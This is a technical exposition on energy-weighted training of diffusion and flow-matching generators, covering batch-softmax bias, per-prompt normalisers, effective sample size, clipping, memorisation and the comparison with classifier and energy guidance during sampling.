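Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that KL(q_B‖p) is never larger than the exact target's KL divergence from p. By this measure, a batch softmax errs towards steering too little. They also give an upper bound on KL(q_B‖p) that can be computed from quantities already available during training. The bound is the average over batches of log B − H, where H = −Σ gᵢ log gᵢ is the entropy of the softmax factors. In the worked example with B = 16, the bound is 1.42, KL(q_B‖p) is 1.18, and the exact target's divergence from p is 1.84.

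The average can exceed the exact target's divergence, but Phan and colleagues proved that it does so by less than log 2, about 0.69, and their numerical search suggests that the real limit may be near 0.15. Neither result requires an upper limit on the weights. In a test with eight possible outcomes, where they could compute every distribution exactly, the estimate was close to the true divergence both when the rewarded outcomes were common under p and when they were rare. However, the estimate measures only how far the batch target has moved from p, not how far it still is from q. A batch with no good samples has nearly equal weights, so its estimate is low, just as it would be if little steering were needed.

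### Removing the bias

The bias arises because each sample contributes to the Ẑ that divides its own weight. Low-energy samples increase Ẑ, so having several in a batch shrinks their weights, and having none inflates the weights of the high-energy samples.

If Ẑ came from samples independent of the current batch, the expected weight would be exp(−βE(x)) · 𝔼[1/Ẑ], which is the exact weight times a constant. *Amortized Population Gibbs Samplers with Neural Sufficient Statistics* (2019) points out that 𝔼[1/Ẑ] is at least 1/Z, by Jensen's inequality, so the constant is at least 1. But a constant only changes the size of the gradients. For an unconditional model, a fixed, rough guess at Z therefore leaves the target intact, whereas a fairly accurate estimate from the same batch distorts it.

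One could exploit this by leaving each sample out of its own denominator. In the worked example with B = 2, that gives exactly 91.7% low energy on average, but the weights then jump between 0.01 and 100, depending on the other sample. Self-normalised weights are biased but far steadier. *Importance Weighted Generative Networks* (2018), an early use of them for training generators, mentions this trade-off as a reason to prefer them in some applications.

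A running average of exp(−βE) over many past batches gives a less erratic estimate of the denominator. If the training program updates the average only after dividing by it, the denominator is nearly independent of the current samples. This method requires one stored number and no extra energy evaluations. However, the average lags behind when the energy function changes during training, as a Q-function often does.

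Computing the softmax over a larger pool also helps, and it can take little extra computation. The weights depend only on the energies, so a program can normalise over thousands of samples and still pass only 16 at a time through the network. The extra computation is in obtaining the energies, and it may be trivial for a stored dataset but considerable for a docking program.

The pool can also be the whole training set. Bobrin and colleagues normalise their frozen weights over the full bank of samples, and divide each small batch's loss by the number of samples in it, not by the sum of their weights. The small batches then add noise but no further bias. *In-Context Batch Black-box Optimization via Flow Matching* (2026) states that the weighted loss matches the weighted distribution of the fixed pool exactly, but is still a biased estimate for the full population, converging as the pool grows.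 In the worked example, a typical pool of 10,000 samples would put between 91.5% and 92.0% on low energy.

Precomputing the weights requires scoring the entire pool before training starts, and again whenever the energy function or the pool changes. Changing β only requires recomputing the exponentials. The total weight also varies from batch to batch, which makes the gradient steps uneven. In a batch of 16 samples, the average weight is 0.09 if none of them has low energy and 1.8 if three do. Drawing samples from the pool in proportion to their weights, and then using the unweighted loss, gives the same expected gradient without this variation. Bobrin and colleagues do this for one of their molecule models.

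Normalising within each small batch biases the estimate, even when the energies are stored. *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching*, the paper on arbitrary proposals, keeps a buffer of samples with their energies and log-densities, mainly because evaluating a sample's density under a flow model takes a lot of computation. Its algorithm then draws a small batch from the buffer and divides by the sum of the weights in that batch.

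Statisticians have also developed corrections for self-normalised estimates. *BR-SNIS* (2022) builds on a procedure that repeatedly selects one sample from a batch according to the weights and includes it among the candidates for the next selection. The distribution of the selected samples approaches the exact target over successive rounds, even with small batches. However, successive selections are correlated, since a sample with a very large weight may be selected many times in a row.

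### One normaliser for each prompt or state

Many generators take an input, such as a text prompt or the state of a robot. Call it c. The target for each input is then

q(x | c) = p(x | c) exp(−βE(x, c)) / Z(c), with Z(c) = 𝔼[exp(−βE(x, c)) | c],

and Z is no longer one number. Inputs whose samples all have high energies have a small Z(c).

Suppose prompt A has two samples with energies 0 and 1, prompt B has two with energies 5 and 6, and β = 1. A program could compute one softmax over all four samples, or a separate one for each prompt.

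| Prompt | Energy | Softmax over all four | Softmax within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| A | 1 | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| B | 5 | 0.49% | 73.1% |
| B | 6 | 0.18% | 26.9% |

In the joint softmax, prompt B has only 0.7% of the weight. The network's best prediction for B is still the same in both columns, because B's two samples keep their ratio of 2.7 to 1 and the small factor they share cancels, as it did when several strengths shared a softmax.

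A real network, with limited capacity and training time, doesn't reach the ideal answer for every prompt. In the joint softmax, the same error adds 148 times as much to the loss on A as on B, so the network mostly learns A. If training started from a pretrained model, the outputs for B would probably stay close to that model's. B may be a harder prompt, on which even the best images score badly, so the prompts that most need improvement can get the least training.

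Bobrin and colleagues keep a separate normaliser for each prompt when they fine-tune an image model and, for small molecules, one for each number of atoms. Total molecular energy usually falls as atoms are added, so a shared normaliser would make large molecules more common. For a model that generates molecules of any size, using separate normalisers changes the target distribution. The plain tilted distribution favours sizes with low energies, while separate normalisers preserve the distribution of sizes in p and tilt only within each size.

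Separate softmaxes lower the cap on effective weights, because each one covers a smaller group of samples. If Falkiewicz and colleagues use K samples for each normaliser, no effective weight can exceed K, however many groups the batch contains. They acknowledge that the gradient is biased for any finite K and that the bias vanishes only as K grows. If a dataset has only one image per caption, a softmax within each caption has a single term and there is no steering.

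This problem is acute in reinforcement learning datasets, because a robot rarely visits the same state twice. Zhang and colleagues solve it by generating more actions. They train a model to imitate the dataset. For each state in a batch, they then sample M = 16 actions from the model, add the recorded action, compute a softmax of βQ over all 17, and train on them with the resulting weights. Each generated action requires a run of the sampler, so they reuse the same set for several epochs. Raising M to 32 or 64 seemed to improve performance slightly, but they kept 16 to save computation.

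With 17 actions, the effective weight of an action is at most 17. If one action in a hundred is good, 84% of sets of 17 contain no good action, so a single round can raise the probability of a good action to at most about 16%. Zhang and colleagues periodically replace the action sets with samples from the improved policy, so later rounds can raise this probability further.

### Stand-ins for log Z

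The exact weight of an action a in state s can also be written as exp(βQ(s, a) − log Z(s)). This suggests subtracting some estimate of how good the state is, instead of summing over many actions. Zhang and colleagues describe two versions from earlier work on diffusion policies, both of the form

exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ),

where τ is 1/β in the notation used here. In one version V(s) is the average Q-value of the policy's actions, and in the other it is the output of a separately trained value network.

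Such a baseline works with one action per state and has no batch-size cap. In the prompt example, subtracting each prompt's mean energy gives A and B the same pair of weights, 1.65 and 0.61. But by Jensen's inequality, V(s)/τ is at most log Z(s), so the weights in a state average more than one whenever the Q-values vary, and the excess depends on their spread. If the Q-values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the weights average exp(β²σ²/2). At β = 3, that is 1.05 for σ = 0.1 and 90 for σ = 1. States in which the choice of action matters a lot therefore dominate training. This might be desirable, but the exact normaliser would give every state an average weight of one.

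Zhang and colleagues object that the value network is an extra network to train, and that the version with average Q-values relies on a crude Gaussian approximation to the policy. They also argue that these methods can't stay aligned with the original data distribution. That last criticism seems too strong for exponential weights on recorded actions, because V depends only on the state, so it cancels from the ideal prediction and the ideal policy is still the tilted one. The criticism does apply to weights that are linear in Q, which they also discuss.

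Another option is to avoid estimating Z(s). *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (2026) multiplies the loss by a positive function of the state, the time and the noised action. Any such function leaves the best velocity unchanged, because the network receives all three as inputs. The paper includes Z(s) as a factor in this function. This factor cancels the 1/Z(s) in the target, leaving a loss weighted by exp(Q/α), where α is 1/β. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the normaliser in each state. States with high Q-values then count for more, just as prompt A did, unless something else compensates.

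For language models, *GFlowRL* (2026) starts from a method that trains an additional network to predict log Z for each prompt. It replaces that network with a batch estimate, the mean over several answers to the same prompt. The gradient computation treats this mean as a constant, so it serves only as a baseline that centres the training signal. This avoids fitting log Z for every prompt but requires sampling several answers per prompt.

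### Penalties other than KL

In all of these cases, normalising means multiplying the weights by a constant. This works because the KL penalty makes the weights exponential. With other penalties, computing unnormalised weights and rescaling them afterwards generally gives the wrong target.

Bobrin and colleagues derive the general rule. Let the penalty be (1/β) 𝔼ₚ[f(w)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one sample to another must bring no gain. So the reward minus the marginal penalty must equal the same constant, ν, for every sample with a positive weight:

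−E(x) − (1/β) f′(w(x)) = ν.

The value of ν must make the weights average one. For the KL penalty, f′(w) = log w, so w = exp(−βE) · exp(−βν). Here the shift by ν becomes a factor, and ν = (1/β) log Z.

Their contrasting case is the half-Pearson penalty, f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, which is half the chi-squared penalty mentioned earlier. Now f′(w) = w − 1, and the weights are

w(x) = max(0, 1 − β(E(x) + ν)).

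The shift is now inside a formula that is linear and clipped at zero, so no factor outside it can replace the shift. In the worked example, 10% of the data has energy 0 and 90% has energy 1. If β is changed to 5, solving for ν gives −0.9. The table compares the correct weights with those obtained by setting ν to zero and rescaling.

| Calculation | Weight at low energy | Weight at high energy | Low-energy share |
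|---|---|---|---|
| Solve for ν | 5.5 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Set ν = 0, then rescale | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Subtract 1 from every energy, set ν = 0, then rescale | 4 | 0.67 | 40% |

The two shortcuts disagree because their results depend on where the zero of energy is set, which should make no difference. With a penalty based on the reverse KL divergence, shifting the energy by the wrong amount can produce negative weights.

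The average weight falls as ν rises, so a simple search finds the value of ν at which it equals one. Conditional models need one search per group. The choice of samples matters more than the search itself. If weights are non-negative and average one within a batch, none can exceed the batch size B, whatever the penalty. In a batch with no low-energy samples, the search returns ν = −1 and every weight is 1, just as in a softmax. Bobrin and colleagues avoid this by solving for ν over the whole bank before training.

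## Unequal weights, small effective samples and missing data

Even with the exact Z, a weighted dataset holds less information than an unweighted one of the same size, because a few samples have most of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size N_eff ranges from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to n, when all n weights are equal. A constant factor on every weight cancels, so the calculation doesn't need Z. For a large sample from p, the effective fraction N_eff/n approaches 1/𝔼ₚ[w²], which equals 1/(1 + Var(w)).

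### Normally distributed energies

Suppose the energies under p follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d, and let s = βd. Then

𝔼ₚ[exp(−βE)] = exp(−βm + s²/2) and 𝔼ₚ[exp(−2βE)] = exp(−2βm + 2s²).

Dividing the square of the first by the second gives an effective fraction of exp(−s²). As before, tilting leaves the spread of normally distributed energies unchanged and lowers their mean by s standard deviations. Half of the target therefore lies below this lower mean, and the last column of the table gives the average number of samples in a batch from p that fall there.

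| s | Effective fraction | Effective samples in a batch of 256 | Batch samples in the target's better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 94 | 41 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 0.03 | 0.35 |

No actual batch can have an effective size below one, so the 0.03 means only that 256 samples are far too few. At s = 3, about seven in ten batches contain no samples from the better half of the target.

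The gradient of the weighted loss is a weighted average of single-sample gradients. If those gradients are unrelated to the weights, the variance of the average is the single-sample variance divided by N_eff. At s = 2, a batch of 256 is therefore as noisy as an unweighted batch of five, and most of the computation goes into samples that hardly affect the step. With the exact Z, rare samples also cause sudden jumps. At s = 3, a sample four standard deviations below the mean energy has a weight of about 1,800. A batch softmax limits the weight to 256 but introduces the bias described earlier.

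A low effective sample size within each batch mainly increases computing time, because later batches contain other samples and a small learning rate averages over them. A low effective sample size across the whole dataset is more serious, because longer training only reuses the same few samples. At s = 3, a dataset of 10,000 samples has an effective size of about 1.2.

### What the dataset leaves out

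Weighting moves probability among the samples drawn from the proposal, p. Suppose one molecule in 10,000 from p is of a wanted kind, and its unnormalised weight is 10,000 times that of the others. In the exact target, the wanted kind has half the probability. The result of training on 10,000 samples from p depends on how many molecules of the wanted kind happen to be among them.

| Wanted molecules in the dataset | Chance | Their share after weighting | Effective sample size |
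|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 18% | 67% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6% | 75% | 5.3 |

The effective sample size looks best when the sample contains nothing of the wanted kind. A low value therefore reliably signals a problem, but a high value is only weak evidence of good coverage. Bobrin and colleagues use it to check the coverage of their sample banks, but state that it doesn't bound the error. Dern and colleagues, in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching*, dropped it as a measure of final quality because it varied a lot between runs and with the model that supplied the densities.

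Missing data also affects methods that don't use weights. One baseline that Bobrin and colleagues rebuilt for drug-like molecules rewards only molecules above a threshold. Only one of the 9,988 usable samples from the pretrained model passed, and none of the molecules generated during training did, so the method had no reward signal after its first update.

Strictly speaking, weighted training on a finite dataset can't generate anything new. Tomiya (2026), in *Lattice Configuration Generation with a Self-Learning Diffusion Model*, writes out the best possible answer. It is the score of

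p̂ₜ(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ pₜ(x | xᵢ),

a sum of noise clouds around the data points, in which gᵢ is the normalised weight of point i. A sampler that follows this score exactly ends on a data point, and on point i with probability gᵢ. As Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain, practical training usually stops at a smoother function that does produce new samples.

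The network produces those new samples by interpolating between data points, and their energy never enters the loss. A molecule halfway between two stable ones, for example, may have overlapping atoms. Generalisation can fill small gaps in the data, but there is no reason to expect it to produce a kind of molecule unlike any in the dataset, let alone with the probability that q gives it.

### Clipping

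The simplest remedy for extreme weights is to cap them at some value c, so that the weight becomes min(w(x), c). After normalisation, the model trains towards

q_c(x) = p(x) min(w(x), c) / 𝔼ₚ[min(w, c)].

The clipped target is again a tilted distribution, but for a different energy. A weight reaches the cap at the energy E_c = −log(cZ)/β, and clipping has the same effect as raising every lower energy to E_c. Samples with energies below E_c therefore keep the same relative proportions as in p. The mean energy of the clipped target lies between those of p and q, so clipping always steers too little.

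The table shows the effect of capping the weights at their 99th percentile when energies are normally distributed. The reduction in mean energy is in standard deviations.

| s | Reduction, exact | Reduction, clipped | Effective fraction, exact | Effective fraction, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 37% | 45% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.8% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.03 | 0.012% | 5.7% |

At s = 3, clipping loses about a third of the reduction but makes the effective sample more than 400 times larger. It also limits control, because with this cap no β can lower the mean by more than 2.67 standard deviations, which is how far the best 1% of p lies below the mean on average.

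When the samples come from another proposal, the weight also contains the proposal's density, so the cap can apply to −βE alone or to the logarithm of the whole weight. Dern and colleagues tried both and chose the second, which worked better, particularly when their density estimates were unreliable. The cap's percentile was often among the settings that mattered most.

### Weaker, flatter or harder selection

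Lowering β also makes the weights more even, and the target is still an exact tilted distribution, but with a weaker tilt. For a given mean energy, the exponential tilt has the smallest KL divergence from p, but not the largest effective sample size, which depends on the variance of the weights. At s = 2, the exponential tilt has an effective fraction of 1.8%, while clipping at s = 3 gives about the same mean energy with an effective fraction of 5.7%.

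The half-Pearson penalty from the previous section gives linear weights and directly penalizes their variance. For a reduction of two standard deviations, it gives the highest possible effective fraction, 7.4%, but excludes 87% of p. Bobrin and colleagues also tested the Cressie–Read-3 penalty, whose weights rise only as the square root of the reward above a cutoff.

Top-k filtering keeps the k lowest-energy samples with equal weights and discards the rest. Keeping the best tenth lowers the mean energy by 1.75 standard deviations, with an effective fraction of 10%, compared with 4.6% for an exponential tilt with the same mean. But the filtered distribution is further from p, with a KL divergence of 2.3 against 1.5 for the tilt, and an excellent sample gets the same weight as one that barely passed.

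Resampling the pool in proportion to the weights, as in the previous section, makes the gradients less noisy and adds no bias of its own, but it doesn't increase the pool's effective size. In the example with one wanted molecule among 10,000, about half of every batch would be copies of that molecule with different noise.

Of these remedies, only a larger pool adds information without changing the target, but the pool size needed rises steeply with the strength s. An effective sample size of 1,000 requires about 55,000 samples at s = 2 and 8.1 million at s = 3.

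### Raising the strength in stages

Another approach is to reach a high β in small steps. If the energies are normally distributed, three equal steps to s = 3 each have an effective fraction of 37%, compared with 0.012% for a single jump. This works only if each step starts from fresh samples of the previous target, which usually means drawing them from the newly trained model. On a fixed dataset, the steps change only the order of training, and the final weights are as unequal as with a single jump.

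Tomiya used the effective sample size to choose how much to increase β at each stage of training. The data were configurations of the XY model, a grid of arrows whose energy is lower when neighbouring arrows align. Tomiya raised β from 0, where exact samples are easy to draw, to 1. A stage went ahead only if the effective sample size was at least 2,000 and at least 10% of the dataset; otherwise Tomiya took a smaller step. On a 4 × 4 grid, steps of up to 0.15 gave effective sample sizes between 49% and 87% of the dataset. On an 8 × 8 grid, the step from 0.6 to 0.75 gave only 6% to 7%, so Tomiya replaced it with steps of 0.1.

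The larger grid has four times as many arrows. If they were independent, the variance of the energy would be four times as large and the effective fraction would be raised to the fourth power, falling from 50% to about 6%. The same applies to molecules, whose total energy is a sum of contributions from many atoms, so a step in β that is safe for a small system can be far too large for a big one.

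With these steps and no clipping, the final 8 × 8 model's proposals passed an acceptance test as often as those of a network trained directly on exact samples at β = 1. The test also corrected the network's errors before the next stage, which most image and molecule generators have no way to do.

### Are heavily weighted samples memorised?

If half the training weight is on one molecule, the model may learn to copy it. Bonnaire and colleagues measured when copying starts in ordinary, unweighted training. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Good images appeared after about 100,000 steps regardless of dataset size. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, so a larger dataset left more time to stop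 training before copying began. The delay still grew with dataset size when every step used all the images, so how often each image is used can't be the only cause.

If the effective sample size replaced the number of images, 32,768 images at s = 2 would behave like 600, and copying would start after about 180,000 steps instead of 9.8 million. At s = 3, the effective sample size would be four, and the model would copy those images long before it could generate good ones. This extrapolation is rough because a single number can't describe a dataset with a few heavily weighted samples and thousands of lightly weighted ones.

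Duplicated samples are closer to weighted training, because k copies of a sample add the same expected loss as one copy with weight k. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on a dataset with a duplicated subset memorised the duplicates and still generalised on the rest. In the paper's theory, a two-layer network likewise stores individual samples where data are sparse and learns local statistics where data are plentiful. Weighted training probably also produces both copies of the most heavily weighted samples and new samples that are less desirable. The average energy wouldn't reveal the copying, because a copy of a low-energy sample also has low energy.

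Evidence conflicts on whether rare samples are more likely to be copied. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises earlier studies that link copying both to duplicates and to samples unlike the rest of the data. A rare sample with a large weight resembles both. But *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that networks reproduced typical samples first when trained on synthetic data built from hierarchical rules, in which every sample was unique. A rare low-energy sample might therefore be copied later than its weight suggests, though neither result comes from training with energy weights.

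Held-out loss is not a reliable sign of memorisation. Bonnaire and colleagues, measuring it at one low noise level, saw it rise before copies appeared, but in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) it kept falling throughout training even as memorisation set in. A more direct check is to compare generated samples with the most heavily weighted training samples. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found less copying with more data, narrower networks and weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

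### Do flexible networks ignore the weights?

Research on classifiers raises the opposite concern, that the weights might end up having no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights. Weight decay restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't. A small replication in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) showed the same pattern.

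The explanation is that a flexible classifier can label every training image correctly and then keep lowering the standard loss by becoming more confident, without ever reaching a minimum. For linear classifiers, the boundary between the classes then approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the points are, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account along these lines in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to the loss function rather than to the size of the network. The weights lose their effect under losses whose tails fall off exponentially, such as cross-entropy, and losses with polynomial tails restore it.

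This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to denoising. The squared error has a finite minimum, and the network can't fit all its targets because the noise is fresh at every step, so the weights determine how it balances the errors. Even with unlimited capacity and a finite dataset, the optimum is the score of p̂ₜ, which contains the weights gᵢ. Longer training brings the network closer to that optimum, whereas in a classifier it removes the conflict between samples that gave the weights their influence.

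This argument has two limits. The first is that weights matter little at low noise, as the toy data showed. At t = 0.1, the two clouds are centred at −0.9 and +0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a network can fit both whatever their weights. The split of samples between −1 and +1 is determined at higher noise, so a network that is inaccurate there can get the split wrong even if its finished samples look perfect.

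The other limit is that the weights can lose their effect when a model takes an input, such as a caption or a robot's state. If every training sample has its own input, a flexible enough network can treat each one separately. Each pair of noised point and input then comes from only one clean sample, whose weight cancels. This is close to what happens with the classifiers. The weights matter only to the extent that the network shares what it learns between similar inputs, and a network that memorises shares less. Several samples per input avoid the problem, which is another reason for Zhang, Zhang and Gu to generate extra actions for each state.

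There is little direct evidence from large denoising networks. Tomiya's result shows that training with weights can work as well as training on exact samples, but the standard network there had only 4,923 parameters. The duplicates experiment shows that giving some samples extra weight affects a flexible network, but not that the network generates samples in the right proportions. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports that models that had memorised heavily reproduced every training image, but some more often than others. The exact minimiser for equal weights would reproduce them all equally often, so a weighted model that memorises could also miss its intended proportions.

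## Weighting in training compared with guidance during sampling

Energy-weighted training changes the model, while guidance, the main alternative, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a push towards low energy to every denoising step during sampling. Some forms of guidance have the same target as the weighted loss, the tilted distribution q. Others, including the most familiar ones, have that target only when the guidance strength is 1.

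### The exact push

To generate q, the sampler needs the score of the noised target, ∇ log qₜ(x). In terms of the intermediate energy defined earlier, the noised target is

qₜ(x) = pₜ(x) exp(−Eₜ(x)) / Z, with Eₜ(x) = −log 𝔼ₚ[exp(−βE(x₀)) | xₜ = x].

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x. Z is a constant and drops out:

∇ log qₜ(x) = ∇ log pₜ(x) − ∇Eₜ(x).

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived this formula in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The trained model supplies ∇ log pₜ(x), so only the exact push, −∇Eₜ(x), is missing. Near t = 0, the noised point almost determines the clean sample, so Eₜ approaches βE. At t = 1, Eₜ is the same everywhere, so the push is zero.

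In the toy data with β = ln 9, the model's own score at the noised value 0 and t = 0.5 is 0 by symmetry, and the exact push is 1.6. Tweedie's formula converts the total score of 1.6 into a predicted clean value of 0.8, the same prediction that the weighted loss gave. With perfect networks, guidance and weighting therefore lead to the same sampler. Guidance is difficult in practice because Eₜ is unknown.

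### Contrastive energy prediction

Lu and colleagues train a second network, f(x, t), to estimate Eₜ. Their method, contrastive energy prediction, repeats these steps:

1. Draw K clean samples from p, each with its energy.
2. Draw one time t and add fresh noise to each sample.
3. Give sample i the label exp(−βEᵢ), computed from the clean version.
4. Apply f to the noised versions and compute the softmax of −f over the K samples, which gives each a predicted share.
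5. Adjust f to reduce −Σᵢ exp(−βEᵢ) log(predicted share of i).

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the K samples in place of classes. The network receives only the noised version, which many clean samples could have produced, so the average label at a noised point is 𝔼ₚ[exp(−βE(x₀)) | xₜ], which equals exp(−Eₜ). Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted shares are proportional to the average labels. At the minimum, f therefore equals Eₜ plus a constant that may depend on t but not on xₜ, so f and Eₜ have the same gradient. Lu and colleagues proved this for any K above 1, given unlimited data and capacity. During sampling, the program computes ∇f by backpropagation and subtracts it from the model's score.

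To keep training stable, Lu and colleagues divide the labels by their sum over the K samples, and they recommend the largest K that memory allows. This is the same biased batch softmax, but the bias has less effect at low noise, where f can match the normalised labels in every batch exactly by equalling βE, whatever the value of K. A weighted loss with a batch softmax, by contrast, trains the model towards the wrong target at every noise level.

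Two further techniques make the method practical. For images, where memory limits K, the samples in one softmax can have different noise levels without changing the optimal solution. For control, Lu and colleagues generate K actions for each state from an imitation model, much as Zhang, Zhang and Gu do.

### Shortcuts

Older methods replaced Eₜ with something easier to compute. One is to train f with a squared error to predict the energy of the clean sample. The best answer is then the average energy, 𝔼ₚ[βE(x₀) | xₜ], instead of the logarithm of an average exponential. By Jensen's inequality, Eₜ is never larger than this average. (Lu and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, but their conclusion that the two differ is correct.)

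Diffusion posterior sampling needs no second network. It evaluates the energy at the model's predicted clean sample and differentiates that energy with respect to the noised point. But the predicted clean sample is an average of possible clean samples, and its energy can be very different from theirs. For example, if the midpoint of two stable molecules has a high energy, the sampler steers away from a noised point that leads only to stable molecules.

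In two-dimensional tests, Lu and colleagues found that contrastive energy prediction came closer to the target than either shortcut, especially at large β.

### What happens when guidance is multiplied by β

The best-known forms of guidance steer towards a class, such as "dog". Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, trains a classifier on noised images to estimate pₜ(c | x), the probability of class c given the noised image x. The sampler adds β times the gradient of its logarithm to the model's score. Classifier-free guidance, due to Ho and Salimans, gets the same gradient without a classifier. It trains a generator that can run with or without the class label, and combines the two scores:

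(1 − β) ∇ log pₜ(x) + β ∇ log pₜ(x | c).

By Bayes' rule, this is again the ordinary score plus β times ∇ log pₜ(c | x).

To compare these methods with energy weighting, let the energy be E(x₀) = −log p(c | x₀). The tilted distribution is then proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^β. At β = 1 this is simply the distribution of class c, and both kinds of guidance are exact. Zhang and colleagues prove that other values of β separate them. The two pushes are the gradients of the logarithms of different quantities:

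- scaled guidance: (𝔼ₚ[p(c | x₀) | xₜ = x])^β
- exact guidance: 𝔼ₚ[p(c | x₀)^β | xₜ = x]

Scaled guidance takes the β-th power of the average class probability, but the exact score requires the average of the β-th powers. Suppose β = 2 and one noised point leads equally often to clean samples with class probability 0.9 and 0.1, while another always leads to a sample with class probability 0.5. Both have an average of 0.5, so scaled guidance gives each a value of 0.25. The exact values are (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 for the first point and 0.25 for the second. For β above 1, scaled guidance undervalues points with uncertain outcomes, because averaging before taking the power understates the contribution of samples with high class probability.

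The toy data show how this changes the push when +1 has class probability 0.9 and −1 has 0.1, again with β = 2 and t = 0.5. The last column shows the push from a network trained to predict the average energy.

| Noised value | Exact push | Scaled guidance | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 | 3.19 | 3.44 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 1.95 | 3.20 | 4.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.85 |

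At a noised value of −1, scaled guidance is less than half as strong as it should be. The exact target contains 81 times as many +1s as −1s, so even here 60% of its points come from +1. At 0, scaled guidance is too strong. It implies a predicted clean value of 1.6, although an average of −1 and +1 cannot exceed 1. Because guidance is too weak at one point and too strong at the other, no single value of β would correct both errors.

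At very low noise the mismatch disappears, but by then the sampler has determined which of several separate groups a sample belongs to. Scaled guidance may still produce good images of a class, but its β doesn't have the same meaning as in q, so the proof that mean energy falls as β increases, at a rate equal to the variance of the energy, doesn't apply.

Contrastive energy prediction can also steer towards a class. Its loss compares images for a given class, rather than classes for a given image as a classifier does. Lu and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 256 × 256 pixels, with 250 sampling steps and a class-conditional generator, the Fréchet inception distance was 4.74 for their method and 4.59 for classifier guidance.

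### The two-dimensional comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested the mismatch on six two-dimensional distributions. They took data and energies from Lu and colleagues' tests, shifted the energies, and assigned points to a class with probability exp(−E). They trained an energy-weighted diffusion model for each β and compared it with classifier-free guidance, drawing 2,000 points per setting. At β = 1, samples from both methods resembled the true distribution. At higher values, samples from classifier-free guidance diverged from it, while those from the energy-weighted model still matched.

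This confirms that the mismatch has visible effects, but it doesn't show that weighting beats guidance in general. The test compared weighting only with a method that targets a different distribution when β exceeds 1, and not with contrastive energy prediction, which has the same target as weighting. Zhang and colleagues also judged the match by eye from plots and reported no distances. Low-energy samples are easy to collect in two dimensions, so we learn little from the test about the unequal weights that cause difficulty in larger problems.

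### Guidance for general flows

The formula with ∇Eₜ relies on Gaussian noise drawn independently of the data. Flow matching also allows other noise distributions, and some versions deliberately pair each data point with nearby noise. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, worked out the push for these cases. With data at t = 0, and noise and data drawn independently, the velocity to add is

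gₜ(x) = 𝔼ₚ[ (exp(−βE(x₀)) / exp(−Eₜ(x)) − 1) uₜ(x | x₀) | xₜ = x ].

The guidance term is the weighted average of the conditional velocities minus their ordinary average. Energy-weighted training learns the weighted average directly, while guidance adds the difference to a model that has learned the ordinary average. The formula for this term contains no gradient, and the term reduces to a multiple of ∇Eₜ only when the noise is Gaussian and independent of the data. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as the first unified framework for guidance in flow models, with classifier and energy guidance as special cases.

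When training pairs noise with data, guidance during sampling can change those pairings. The general guidance formula includes a factor that corrects for this. Feng and colleagues set the factor to one, which leaves the correction out, and acknowledge that the guidance can point in the wrong direction if the pairing is strong.

On two-dimensional data with non-Gaussian noise, the gradient from contrastive energy prediction produced badly distorted samples, as expected, since its proof does not cover this case. Two methods based on the general formula almost reproduced the target. One trains networks to estimate the push, while the other, Monte Carlo guidance, needs no training. At each step, Monte Carlo guidance estimates the averages from N samples with known energies, weighting each sample by how likely it is to have produced the current noised point. The method's error fell steadily as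 N rose from 5 to 10,000.

Monte Carlo guidance failed on images. Feng and colleagues used it to restore damaged photographs of faces, with an energy that measures the mismatch between the generated face and the damaged photograph. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the original, was between 8.6 and 10.1 decibels, against 27 to 28 for the best approximate methods, which use gradients. They explain that such a complicated energy would require an infeasible number of samples. The failure may follow from the formula. If one stored image is far closer to the noised point than all the others, it dominates both averages, so its weight divided by the average weight is 1 and the guidance vanishes. The scores were nearly the same for filling in a missing region, sharpening and enlarging, as one would expect from a sampler with almost no guidance.

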